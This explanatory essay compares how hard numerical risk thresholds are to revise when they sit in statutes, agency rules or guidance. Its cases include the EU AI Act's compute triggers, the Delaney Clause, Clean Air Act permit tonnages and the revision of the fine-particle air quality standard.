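# Numerical risk thresholds in statutes, agency rules and guidance: how hard each is to revise

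## Numerical risk thresholds and the legal texts that hold them

A numerical risk threshold is a number in a legal text that triggers a duty, a ban or a presumption about risk when something crosses it. Food law sets such thresholds for carcinogens and contaminants, air law for soot and toxic gases, and radiation law for dose. AI law has added a few since 2023, most of them based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A legislature can write the number into a statute, an agency can put it in a binding rule, or an authority can publish it as non-binding guidance. That choice determines who can change the number later, what steps they must follow, and whose objections they may have to overcome.

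Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, one compute threshold is in the law itself and another is in Commission guidelines. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, but doesn't set an amount of compute at which a model becomes one. In April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, suggested 10^22 FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published 87 days later, set the figure at 10^23. The threshold in the Act is 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and its developer takes on heavier duties. That figure was unchanged in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official online text of the law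 as of 27 July 2026, although the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) had amended the Act that same month.

### Limits, accepted risks and triggers

An exposure limit caps how much of something may reach a person or place, measured for example in millirem of radiation a year or micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. An accepted risk is a probability of harm that the law tolerates, classically one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime of exposure. A trigger determines whom the law covers, and is measured in tons of pollutant a year in air law and in FLOP in AI law. Exceeding a trigger is lawful and only brings legal duties, unlike exceeding a limit, which is usually a violation.

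Regulators can calculate an exposure limit from an accepted risk. For a carcinogen, they commonly assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, so that lifetime risk R = q × d, where d is the daily dose and q is the potency that toxicologists estimate from animal or human data. If the law accepts a risk of one in a million, the limit is d = 10^-6 / q. If a new study doubles the estimate of q, the limit should halve. An exposure limit therefore goes out of date when the science of the harm changes, but a toxicology study cannot overturn the accepted risk, which depends on a judgement about how much risk people should have to put up with.

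A trigger can go out of date without any new finding about harm, because a change in the population it sorts can make it sort badly. For example, what a developer can get out of a given amount of compute changes from year to year. By contrast, a given dose of benzene has the same effect on the body as it did in 1980, and only the knowledge of that effect has improved.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. According to the report, most risks vary continuously, so any threshold separates some cases that are nearly alike. The fit gets worse as a threshold ages, and a compute threshold can become either too high or too low. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists reasons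 to move it in each direction. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it include a society that has learned to live with a capability and a regulator with too few people to assess every model.

Training compute has also grown unusually fast. According to the same study, it grew four- to five-fold a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024. At that pace it grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so a threshold that only the largest training runs could cross when it was adopted would be a tenth of their compute less than two years later. It is hard to predict how many models will exceed it by then. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models over 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range for an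 agency to plan its staffing.

Whether to raise or lower the compute trigger depends on its purpose. A trigger meant to find the most advanced models of the moment should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to catch every model with a given capability should fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues put this choice to policymakers as an open question, though they lean towards the first aim and would have the trigger pick out the top 10 to 20 models. New evidence about compute can therefore support opposite revisions, whereas new evidence that a poison is more or less dangerous than people thought supports a change in only one direction.

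Some writers on AI policy use "risk threshold" more narrowly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) applies the term only to numbers stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. It treats compute thresholds as an initial filter that should never determine whether a risk is acceptable. This distinction makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model. The wider sense works better for comparing legal procedures, because amending a statute takes the same votes whatever the number in it measures.

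### The instruments

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. An agency rule is a binding rule that an agency makes under a statute. In the United States, agencies usually make rules by notice and comment, which means they publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and issue a final rule with reasons. The nearest European equivalent is a delegated act, which the Commission uses to amend or add "non-essential" elements of a law (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Either the Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act. Guidance is a non-binding text in which an authority explains how it reads the law or when it will act.

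In American law, a "regulation" is an agency rule, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the law and AI think tank LawAI, uses the word that way when it separates statutory from regulatory definitions. An EU Regulation, such as the AI Act, is legislation. The law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states in its opening that the European Parliament and Council adopted it, working from a Commission proposal. The AI Act's 10^25 figure is therefore in a statute, on the same level as a number in an Act of Congress.

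| Instrument | Who may start a change | Who must consent | Evidence required | Who can challenge it in court | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | US: any member of Congress. EU: almost always the Commission | US: both chambers and the President, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto. EU: Parliament and Council | US: none. EU: reasons, and usually an impact assessment from the Commission | Those with standing, and only for breach of the Constitution or the EU Treaties | Yes |
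| Agency rule (US) | The agency; anyone may petition it | The agency's leadership, often after White House review; Congress can later overturn the rule by passing a law | A public record that supports the number, and answers to significant comments | Anyone the rule injures, on the agency's powers, procedure or reasoning | Yes |
| EU delegated act | The Commission | Nobody has to vote in favour; Parliament or Council can object and block it | Whatever grounds the parent statute names | Member states and EU institutions; companies only if it concerns them directly | Yes |
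| Guidance | The authority that issued it | As a rule, nobody outside that authority | As a rule, none | Hard for anyone; courts mostly wait for a binding decision that rests on it | No |

A threshold can belong to more than one of these rows, which matters for nearly every case that follows. A legislature can put a number in a statute and, in the same article, give someone else the power to change it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. How hard a number is to revise therefore depends both on where it is printed and on whether the statute provides a shorter route to changing it. The words "when necessary" also leave the Commission considerable discretion. LexisNexis notes that where a law doesn't specify timing, the Commission may decide when to adopt such measures.

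Agency rules and statutes differ more than the table suggests in who can challenge them in court and on what grounds. An American court can strike down an agency's number without finding anything wrong with the science, if it decides that Congress never gave the agency the power to make that choice. A number that Congress wrote into a statute can't be struck down on that ground. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political significance, and LawAI thinks an agency's definition of "frontier AI" could plausibly count as such a matter in some contexts.

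Guidance has more force in practice than the "No" in its row implies. The Commission states in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. A company whose model is just above 10^23 FLOP is free to disagree with them, but the Commission can fine it. The guidelines also allow exceptions to the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the general-purpose category even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can fall inside it if it is general enough. A somewhat wrong figure matters less when the authority can make exceptions in both directions.

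Guidance can also change what a statutory number covers, without changing the number, by setting out how to measure the quantity. For the AI Act, the Commission did this in an annex to the same guidelines. Developers need not count compute spent on evaluating a model, for instance, or on generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, and they may estimate the total to within 30%. If a developer reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP in good faith, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold. A change to the counting rules would move some models across the threshold without a vote in Parliament or a delegated act.

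### Formal difficulty and observed revision

There are two ways to judge how hard a number is to revise, and they can give different answers. Formal difficulty, which a lawyer can determine from the legal texts, is how many steps lie between a proposal and a new number in force, and how many people can reject the change along the way. Observed revision is how often the number has changed and how long each change took. This revision time runs from the first official step to the day the new number takes legal effect.

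Guidance is formally the easiest instrument to revise, and a statute with no delegation in it is the hardest. Delegated acts and American agency rules fall in between, but their order is less clear. A delegated act faces two possible vetoes but a light burden of proof, whereas an American agency seldom has to worry about a vote in Congress but must build a record that will survive judicial review. Which is harder to revise probably depends on whether the opposition is mainly political or legal.

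The AI Act shows that a formally easier revision procedure can go unused while a harder one is completed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission could revise the 10^25 figure on its own by delegated act and that France and Germany wanted it higher. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Three months later, the Parliament and the Council completed the full legislative procedure, which is formally harder, to amend other parts of the Act.

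Nobody was ever subject to the guideline figure of 10^22 FLOP. It was a draft, and the AI Office had warned in the consultation paper that it was likely to change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) noted that even the final text was still awaiting translation and formal adoption at the end of July 2025. The 87-day revision is therefore good evidence that an authority can change a figure quickly before committing to it, but weak evidence of how quickly a settled guidance figure can change. The food and nuclear cases are a better test of that.

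A threshold that has gone unrevised for thirty years may be hard to revise, or it may still be right. The way to tell is to check whether the evidence behind it has changed in that time and whether anyone asked those with the power to revise it to do so.

### Evidence and pressure

People who want numerical risk thresholds to be easy to revise mostly worry about different failures than people who want them to be hard to revise.

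A threshold that is not revised can stop serving its purpose. A limit based on old toxicology leaves people exposed to a harm that scientists have since measured better. An outdated trigger makes an authority spend time on things that no longer matter, or miss things that do. The case for revision is especially strong for AI. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different had they written a year earlier, and they suggest reviews twice a year.

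The opposite worry is that whoever can update a number can also be pressured. Regulated companies have money at stake in every revision, governments want to keep companies from leaving, and an agency may want to extend its own reach. LawAI reports the fear that broad discretion to update a law's scope will lead agencies to extend it into areas legislators never had in mind, along with doubts that state agencies have the staff or knowledge to update it well. Erben and colleagues identify a subtler form of influence, in which leading AI companies time their disclosures to steer the threshold. Developers also want stable rules, since a training run takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, and the threshold could change partway through. A statute that is hard to amend offers protection against all these problems, but it also blocks well-founded revisions.

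LawAI proposes leaving updates to an agency but limiting its power through reviews at predictable intervals, a set procedure, and a restricted range of options. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) is less hopeful that updating the criteria for covering a model will work, and proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead. This would remove the compute trigger, but the law would still need a criterion for which companies are large.

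The dispute is hard to settle in any single case because the number that the evidence supports is often the one that interested parties are pressing for. Erben and colleagues wanted the 10^25 threshold raised to 10^26 because the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would overwhelm the people assessing them. According to Bertuzzi, France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own firms. Knowing who is asking for a change is not enough to tell the two motives apart. Published reasons help more because outsiders can check them. Agency rulemaking is slow in good part because agencies must produce reasons that survive this checking.

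## Numbers fixed by the legislature: cancer risk in food and tonnage limits in air law

If a legislature writes a threshold into a statute and keeps the power to revise it, an agency can't change it, even with good evidence. Two long-standing American laws contain such thresholds. Since 1958, food law has banned any additive that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds to cause cancer in people or laboratory animals. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required a permit to build a plant that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, or 250 tons in some industries. In both cases, the agency in charge came to think that the threshold produced absurd results, substituted its own and lost in court.

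### A threshold of zero

Lawyers call the food ban the Delaney Clause, after James Delaney, the New York congressman who pressed for it. Once FDA has found that an additive induces cancer, the clause forbids it to approve the additive at any dose. Congress passed almost the same clause for colour additives in 1960, and another for animal drugs in 1968. None of the clauses states a number, but they amount to a threshold of zero. In the formula for an exposure limit, d = R / q, if the accepted risk R is zero, so is the permitted dose d, however low the potency q. As Merrill noted in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause* (1988), better analytical chemistry also tightens the ban without any amendment, because chemists find traces of additives in food that earlier instruments could not detect.

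Congress added the clause in a hurry. According to the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the House committee published its report on the 1958 food additives bill on 28 July without the clause, and Delaney persuaded the committee to add it before the floor debate on 13 August. FDA had opposed the clause, arguing that the bill already kept out unsafe additives and did not need to mention cancer specifically. Its parent department then gave way. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, quotes the letter in which the department told Congress it did not object to mentioning cancer if that would calm people who wanted it mentioned.

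Two years later the government argued for the colour clause with more conviction. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts the legislative history in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, told Congress that nobody could say what a safe dose of a carcinogen was, and promised to come back and ask for more discretion if scientists ever worked one out. Some scientists wanted the Secretary to be able to allow minute amounts immediately, but the House committee refused because that would weaken the clause. In 1960, therefore, Congress expected to revise the clause by hearing the new evidence itself and passing another law.

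### FDA's one-in-a-million exception

The clause left FDA to decide whether a substance was an "additive", whether a test was appropriate, and whether the animals' tumours amounted to cancer that the substance had caused. Merrill, who was FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, writes that pressure on these decisions grew as toxicologists tested more chemicals by more sensitive methods and found that some long-established, popular ingredients caused tumours. The result was "irresistible incentives to reinterpret or ignore" what Congress had written. FDA began with small reinterpretations. It approved Green No. 5, a dye containing a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals, and an appeals court upheld the approval in 1984.

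In August 1986 FDA went further and approved two dyes that it acknowledged were themselves carcinogens, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which were used in lipstick, face powder and other cosmetics. A panel of government scientists estimated users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. FDA considered this "effectively no risk", and said that, as a general rule, the clause would not apply to risks below one in a million. It relied on the de minimis doctrine, under which courts sometimes let an agency disregard trivial matters that a statute literally covers.

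Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won on the law, although the D.C. Circuit accepted FDA's risk figures and called the risks trivial. For comparison, the court cited an estimate that eating one peanut every 250 days, with as much aflatoxin (a mould toxin) as FDA permits, carries a lifetime risk of one in a million. FDA controls such contaminants through action levels, which are guidance. The court also accepted that the ban might make people less safe, because a cosmetics maker that can't use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million.

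FDA lost because the law barred it from listing any dye that induces cancer, whereas for every other hazard a neighbouring provision required FDA to weigh probable exposure, cumulative effects and other factors. The House committee had also rejected a proposal very like FDA's exception. FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk to people does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, but the judges rejected this as the same exception in another form. They wrote that if the rule had bad results, Congress had expected FDA to ask for a change in the law. They thought the time to ask might already have come, but that only Congress could make the change.

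### Pesticides and the 1996 amendment

Because the court had ruled only on colours, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the limits on pesticide residues in food, saw room to treat those residues differently. For raw crops, the law required EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against the need for an adequate food supply. But residues in processed food counted as food additives, so the Delaney Clause applied to them, with one exemption. A residue was lawful, even if it was a carcinogen, when its concentration in the processed food was no higher than the limit for the raw crop.

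EPA read that exemption narrowly. It applied the clause whenever drying, milling or juicing concentrated a residue at all (Bauer, *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, 1997). If a pesticide failed under the clause, EPA also refused to set a limit for it on the raw crop, because farmers can't tell in advance which part of a harvest will go to a processor. A ban on certain residues in processed food could therefore keep a pesticide off the whole crop.

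In 1987 the National Research Council compared the clause with a rule against any residue, on raw or processed food, that carried a cancer risk above one in a million. Bauer reports the estimates for 28 pesticides: the clause would cut dietary cancer risk by about 55% and revoke 51% of existing limits, while the one-in-a-million rule would cut the risk by 98% and revoke 32%. The clause did worse because it did not target the riskiest residues, many of which were on raw food. It also favoured old pesticides over new ones. Old pesticides were approved before tests were sensitive enough to show that they caused cancer, whereas a safer replacement could fail a modern test because of a very small effect.

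EPA announced in 1988 that it would approve pesticides with a cancer risk below one in a million, and might approve riskier ones if their benefits were large enough. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states struck the policy down. The judges followed the reasoning of the dye case and again left any change to Congress. EPA expected the decision to affect about 35 pesticides, more than a tenth of those used on food crops.

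Senator Edward Kennedy had already introduced a bill in 1989 to write a cancer risk limit of one in a million into the statute for all food. A committee approved it, but the Bush administration objected because the bill barred EPA from counting a pesticide's benefits and let states set stricter limits. Three more proposals followed in 1993. Bauer attributes the delay partly to public fear of weaker rules and partly to the eight congressional committees and four agencies that had jurisdiction over the subject.

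The Food Quality Protection Act passed the House by 417 votes to none and became law in August 1996, 38 years after the clause and seven years after Kennedy's bill. The seven years are the better measure of how hard the number was to revise, because it was not until 1985 that EPA identified 53 of the 289 pesticides then used on food as possible carcinogens.

The Act left the wording of the Delaney Clause unchanged but, as Turner explains, excluded all pesticide residues from the definition of "food additive". In exchange, environmental groups got a stricter standard for raw food and an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The new statutory test is a "reasonable certainty of no harm". EPA has to interpret this phrase, where it previously had a fixed threshold. The one-in-a-million figure that gives the phrase a value is outside the statute, in the bill's accompanying committee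 report, which explains the law but has no binding force.

It is unclear how much of the trouble the statute caused. Bauer blames the clause for holding raw and processed food to different standards. Turner replies that the exemption already allowed the same residue in both, so the inconsistency never existed. If Turner is right, EPA could have eased part of the problem by using its power to read the exemption more generously. That reading still would not have allowed a pesticide that processing concentrates above the limit for the raw crop.

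### Red No. 3

A second bill in 1996 would have replaced the zero threshold for food, colour and animal feed additives with a standard of negligible risk, but it never came to a vote in committee. The clause therefore still applied in full to Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and medicines.

By 1990, FDA had known for years that Red No. 3 caused thyroid tumours in male rats. That year it cited the clause to end the dye's use in cosmetics, but left it on the permanent list for food, where it had been since 1969. In 1992 FDA announced that it would revoke the food listing too, then dropped the plan because of the resources required, according to FDA's *FD&C Red No. 3*. For more than thirty years, American companies could use the dye in foods such as maraschino cherries but not in cosmetics such as lipstick. The clause forbids FDA to approve a carcinogen but sets no deadline for withdrawing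 an old approval, so FDA could weaken the rule in practice by leaving old approvals in place.

Public Citizen, which won the 1987 case, and other advocacy organisations forced the issue with a petition. It was officially filed on 15 November 2022, according to the Federal Register's *Filing of Color Additive Petition* (2023), and FDA granted it in January 2025. In its order, FDA attributed the tumours to a hormonal mechanism specific to rats and revoked the approvals "as a matter of law" (Federal Register, 2025). FDA (2025) said in its announcement that the mechanism does not occur in humans. The IACM, the colour manufacturers' trade association, pointed to a passage in which FDA concludes that the dye meets the ordinary safety standard of a reasonable certainty of no harm. Without the clause, FDA would therefore have rejected the petition.

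The agency took the same position in 2018, when it withdrew flavourings such as benzophenone and said that the probability of cancer was irrelevant under the clause. The ban on Red No. 3 takes effect on 15 January 2027 in food and a year later in medicines. The revision time for food is four years and two months counted from the petition, or nearly 35 years counted from the 1992 announcement.

The petitioners, quoted in Roll Call, welcomed the order, saying it followed "the clear dictates of the law" after decades of delay. Samuels, in *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*, accepts that the law required it and calls on Congress to change the law so that FDA can take dose into account. Shaheen, in *Red Flags for Red 3*, expects manufacturers to go to court again. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous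 statute. That probably won't help the manufacturers much, because the D.C. Circuit found the Delaney Clause clear in 1987 and refused to defer to FDA, and FDA now reads the clause as the court did.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026), or FRESH Act, would use the 1996 technique again by taking "common food ingredients" out of the definition of a food additive. The 1958 clause covers only food additives, so it would not apply to those ingredients. They are whatever people ordinarily ate, or could buy as food, by 1 January 1958, and may include "any substance derived from such ingredients". How much the bill would exempt depends heavily on that last phrase, because a purified extract can be very different from the plant it came from.

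The Environmental Working Group (EWG, 2026) told a House subcommittee in April that a bill before it would let hundreds of substances escape FDA review "through legal redefinitions". The bill's new definition would not have protected Red No. 3, because colour additives have their own definition and clause. CHLPI's *FRESH Act and Preemption Provision* (2026), an August analysis from a health law centre at Harvard, still described the bill as a draft and focused on a section that would override state food rules. California banned Red No. 3 through such a rule in October 2023, over a year before FDA acted.

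### Saccharin

Saccharin got very different treatment. In March 1977 FDA announced that it would ban this artificial sweetener, in use since the early 1900s, after Canadian scientists found bladder tumours in rats that had eaten large amounts of it. On 23 November President Carter signed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which kept FDA from imposing the ban for 18 months and required a warning label on products instead. Congress kept extending the suspension, and FDA withdrew the proposed ban in 1991. The label requirement ended in 2000. By then, scientists had concluded that the tumours came from a mechanism specific to rats.

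Red No. 3 also caused tumours through a mechanism specific to rats, but Congress did not intervene. The size of the risk does not explain why saccharin fared better than the dyes either. FDA estimated in 1977 that one diet drink a day for life might cause up to four cancers per 10,000 people, 3,600 times its worst-case figure for Red No. 19.

Saccharin had millions of regular users, many of them diabetic, and they had no other calorie-free sweetener because the government had taken cyclamate off the market in 1970. They complained to Congress in great numbers. The cosmetic dyes had a trade association behind them, but lipstick buyers could switch to another shade. Saccharin's defenders also asked for much less than the pesticide reformers did. Congress could postpone the saccharin ban without deciding what risk of cancer is acceptable, and it left the clause unchanged.

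### Permits by the ton

The Clean Air Act itself sets the emission levels at which a plant needs a permit, and it provides no procedure for changing them. The national air quality standards, by contrast, are agency rules that EPA must review every five years. A company needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of any air pollutant, or 100 tons if the plant is in a listed industry such as oil refining. To get the permit, it must install the best available emission controls. Under a second programme, from 1990, a plant that could emit 100 tons a year also needs a permit to operate.

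These figures cover large industrial plants when applied to pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, but almost any large building with a boiler when applied to carbon dioxide. By EPA's standard emission factors, a small boiler emits 100 pounds of nitrogen oxides and 120,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per million cubic feet of natural gas. A boiler that emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide a year therefore emits only about 170 pounds of nitrogen oxides, less than a thousandth of the trigger.

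This was harmless until the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. EPA set greenhouse gas limits for new cars in 2010, and it read the Act as then applying the permit triggers to greenhouse gases too. It estimated that construction permit applications would rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, sites needing an operating permit from under 15,000 to 6.1 million, and the yearly cost of administering operating permits from $62 million to $21 billion.

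EPA responded with the "Tailoring Rule" in June 2010, eight months after proposing it. A plant would need a permit for greenhouse gases alone only if it could emit 100,000 tons a year of carbon dioxide equivalent. The owner of an existing plant of that size would need a construction permit for any change that added 75,000 tons. The 75,000-ton figure also determined when a plant that already needed a permit because of other pollutants had to control its greenhouse gases. EPA argued that applying the statute's numbers literally would produce absurd results and that it could not administer them. It took both arguments from *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 case about the same construction permits. FDA had also relied on that case for its dye exception.

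The Supreme Court rejected the new figures in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that an agency may not rewrite clear statutory terms to suit its own policy. The Court took the absurd results, which EPA had used to justify changing the numbers, as a sign that EPA had misread the words "any air pollutant". Five justices held that those words, as used in the permit triggers, do not include greenhouse gases. The ruling left the 100-ton and 250-ton thresholds intact but narrowed which emissions count towards them. Justice Breyer, dissenting on this point, would have read into the Act an exception for sources that it would be absurd to regulate.

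EPA lost little in practice. Plants that needed a permit anyway produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from American stationary sources, and seven justices agreed that EPA could require those plants to control the gases. The plants the Court excluded accounted for another 3%. The Court also allowed EPA to exempt a plant from these controls if its greenhouse gas emissions were trivial. FDA had asked for much the same freedom and been refused, but here the statute set no number for EPA to contradict. In 2009 the House passed a climate bill that would have exempted greenhouse gases from the construction permits, but it died in the Senate.

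### The 1970 tailpipe standards

Carmakers got Congress to revise its emission requirements more than once. The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and the same cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. No company yet knew how to do this, and Congress intended the requirements to force them to find out. The Act let EPA delay the deadlines once, by one year. EPA refused at first, then granted the delay in 1973 after an appeals court overturned its refusal.

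Congress postponed the standards again in 1974, during the energy crisis, and let EPA add another year, which it did in 1975. By August 1977 the industry was about to start building 1978 models that it could not legally sell. Congress moved the deadlines to 1980 and 1981 and relaxed the final nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. In 1990 it passed a law restoring the 0.4-gram limit starting with 1994 models, 18 years after the original deadline.

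The original numbers did have an effect in the meantime. Automakers fitted catalytic converters to most American cars of the 1975 model year to meet interim limits. A standard that EPA could have relaxed whenever the industry asked might have had less effect, though this can't be tested.

### Pressure, workarounds and the case for zero

Because the agencies could not rewrite these numbers, the pressure for revision went into definitions, delay, lawsuits and, occasionally, amendments. Congress passed the amendments when the existing number was about to hurt a large group that could make itself heard: saccharin users, carmakers with a new model year ahead of them, or farmers who stood to lose 35 pesticides. An agency workaround can delay an amendment, and may help keep a bad number in the statute, by making the number bearable. EPA's 100,000-ton threshold would have spared millions of building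 owners a permit, and so spared Congress their complaints. FDA's long inaction on Red No. 3 gave candy makers little reason to lobby for repeal.

Defenders of the Delaney Clause say it did what Congress chose, and they don't accept that zero was a bad number. Turner separates how much cancer risk to accept from who decides, and values the clause because it took that decision away from regulators. Merrill is more sympathetic to FDA's difficulties, but one of his arguments supports this reading. He says a sentence in a committee report would have been enough if Congress had only wanted to endorse FDA's judgement of the day and leave the agency free to follow the science.

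How far the defence extends depends on why Congress chose zero. In 1960 Flemming made a scientific claim, that nobody could calculate a safe dose of a carcinogen, and a judgement, that people who already face carcinogens they can't avoid shouldn't have to eat more for no good reason. Risk assessment has weakened the scientific claim but not the judgement, since by 1986 FDA could estimate the danger of Orange No. 17. The judgement is most persuasive for a dye, which nobody needs, and less so for a pesticide that protects a harvest or the only sweetener a diabetic can buy. Congress has made exceptions for pesticides and the sweetener but kept the ban on dyes.

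## Agency rules with a review deadline: national air quality standards

The Clean Air Act states its permit triggers in tons but sets no numerical limit on pollution in outdoor air. Instead, it requires EPA to set primary air quality standards, which protect health, at levels "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA has set these standards by rule, as concentrations, for six common pollutants, including lead, ozone and particles. Since 1977 the Act has also required EPA, every five years, to complete a "thorough review" of each standard and the science behind it, and to make whatever revisions are appropriate.

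### What Congress left to EPA

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient, but no stricter than necessary. It also recognised that some pollutants, including fine particles, do some harm at any concentration above zero. For such pollutants, EPA has to decide how much risk to accept. Congress set the accepted risk at zero for food additives, but it left the decision for air to the EPA Administrator, and a new Administrator may decide differently.

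As a check, Congress required a panel of outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), to review the science and recommend changes about a year before each five-year deadline. The Administrator can reject its advice but must explain why. The Administrator also chooses the committee's members, so a new administration can replace them before the committee gives its advice.

### One revision, step by step

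EPA's last change to a particle standard began in June 2021, when the Biden administration decided to reconsider the annual limit for fine particles, or PM2.5. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come from fires, engines, power plants and dust. Scientists link them to heart attacks and early death. EPA had reviewed the limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air and kept it in December 2020, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration.

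EPA normally begins a revision by writing an "integrated science assessment", which surveys the research on a pollutant's effects and can take years. This time it kept its 2019 assessment and added a supplement on newer studies, published in May 2022. A separate policy assessment set out which limits the evidence could support. CASAC reviewed both documents in draft. Its letter on the policy assessment is dated 18 March 2022, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group. All CASAC members thought 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11.

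After a White House review, EPA began notice and comment in January 2023 by publishing a proposal for a limit between 9 and 10. It received hundreds of thousands of comments and had to answer the significant ones in writing, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Administrator signed the final rule, with a limit of 9, on 7 February 2024. EPA published it on 6 March and it took effect on 6 May, so the revision lasted about 35 months.

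Opponents of an air quality standard have 60 days from publication to challenge it, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear the case. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA*, the first challengers filed on the day of publication, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary.

EPA derived the limit of 9 from the science by a method it could have applied differently. Epidemiologists compare illness and death in places with cleaner and dirtier air, and each study reports the average concentration its subjects breathed. A study is most informative near that average, where most of its data lie. In 2020 the Administrator used the mean of these averages across the main American studies, 13.5, and concluded that the existing limit of 12 was already below it. In 2024 a different Administrator used the lowest average in the key studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it. The study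 reporting 9.3 was new, which explains some of the difference, but choosing between the mean and the lowest value is a judgement about how cautious to be.

Even the cautious method did not lead to exactly 9. The monitor that determines whether an area complies usually records more pollution than most residents breathe. EPA's analysis found that a limit 15% to 18% above a study's average would generally keep people's exposure below that average. For the study with an average of 9.3, that means a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. The Administrator chose a lower limit to protect people who live near those monitors, where the air is dirtiest.

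### How long rulemaking takes

Thirty-five months is fairly quick for an important American rule. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, timed 16 rules from four agencies, including EPA. They took about four years on average and ranged from one year to nearly 14. GAO attributed the differences to the complexity of the subject, managers' changing priorities, and the amount of review inside and outside the agency. In a 2012 study of workplace safety, where the legal standard of proof is unusually demanding, GAO found that 58 standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19.

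Many legal scholars blame rulemaking procedure for the difficulty of revising agency rules. Since the 1970s, courts have examined agencies' reasoning more closely, while presidents and Congress have added analyses that agencies must complete before issuing a rule. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that agencies had responded by writing ever longer justifications, starting fewer rules and leaving old ones alone. Scholars call this ossification. If it is real, numbers in agency rules should go out of date much as numbers in statutes do.

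Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on far more rules than GAO had. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules from 1983 to 2006 to compare rules that faced extra procedural requirements with rules that didn't. The extra requirements did not generally slow rules down, and some were associated with faster completion. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) followed the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, a period that begins well before the courts became stricter. It found only weak signs of ossification, and the department kept issuing many rules fairly quickly.

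Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that most rules are routine and uncontested. The ossification claim was about the few rules with large economic stakes, and the Interior Department issues few of those. Counts of rules also miss any that an agency never starts because it expects to lose in court. GAO's small sample is probably the better guide to how long a contested risk number takes to revise, because it consisted mostly of significant rules. But GAO had no comparison group, so its averages can't show how much of the time was due to procedure.

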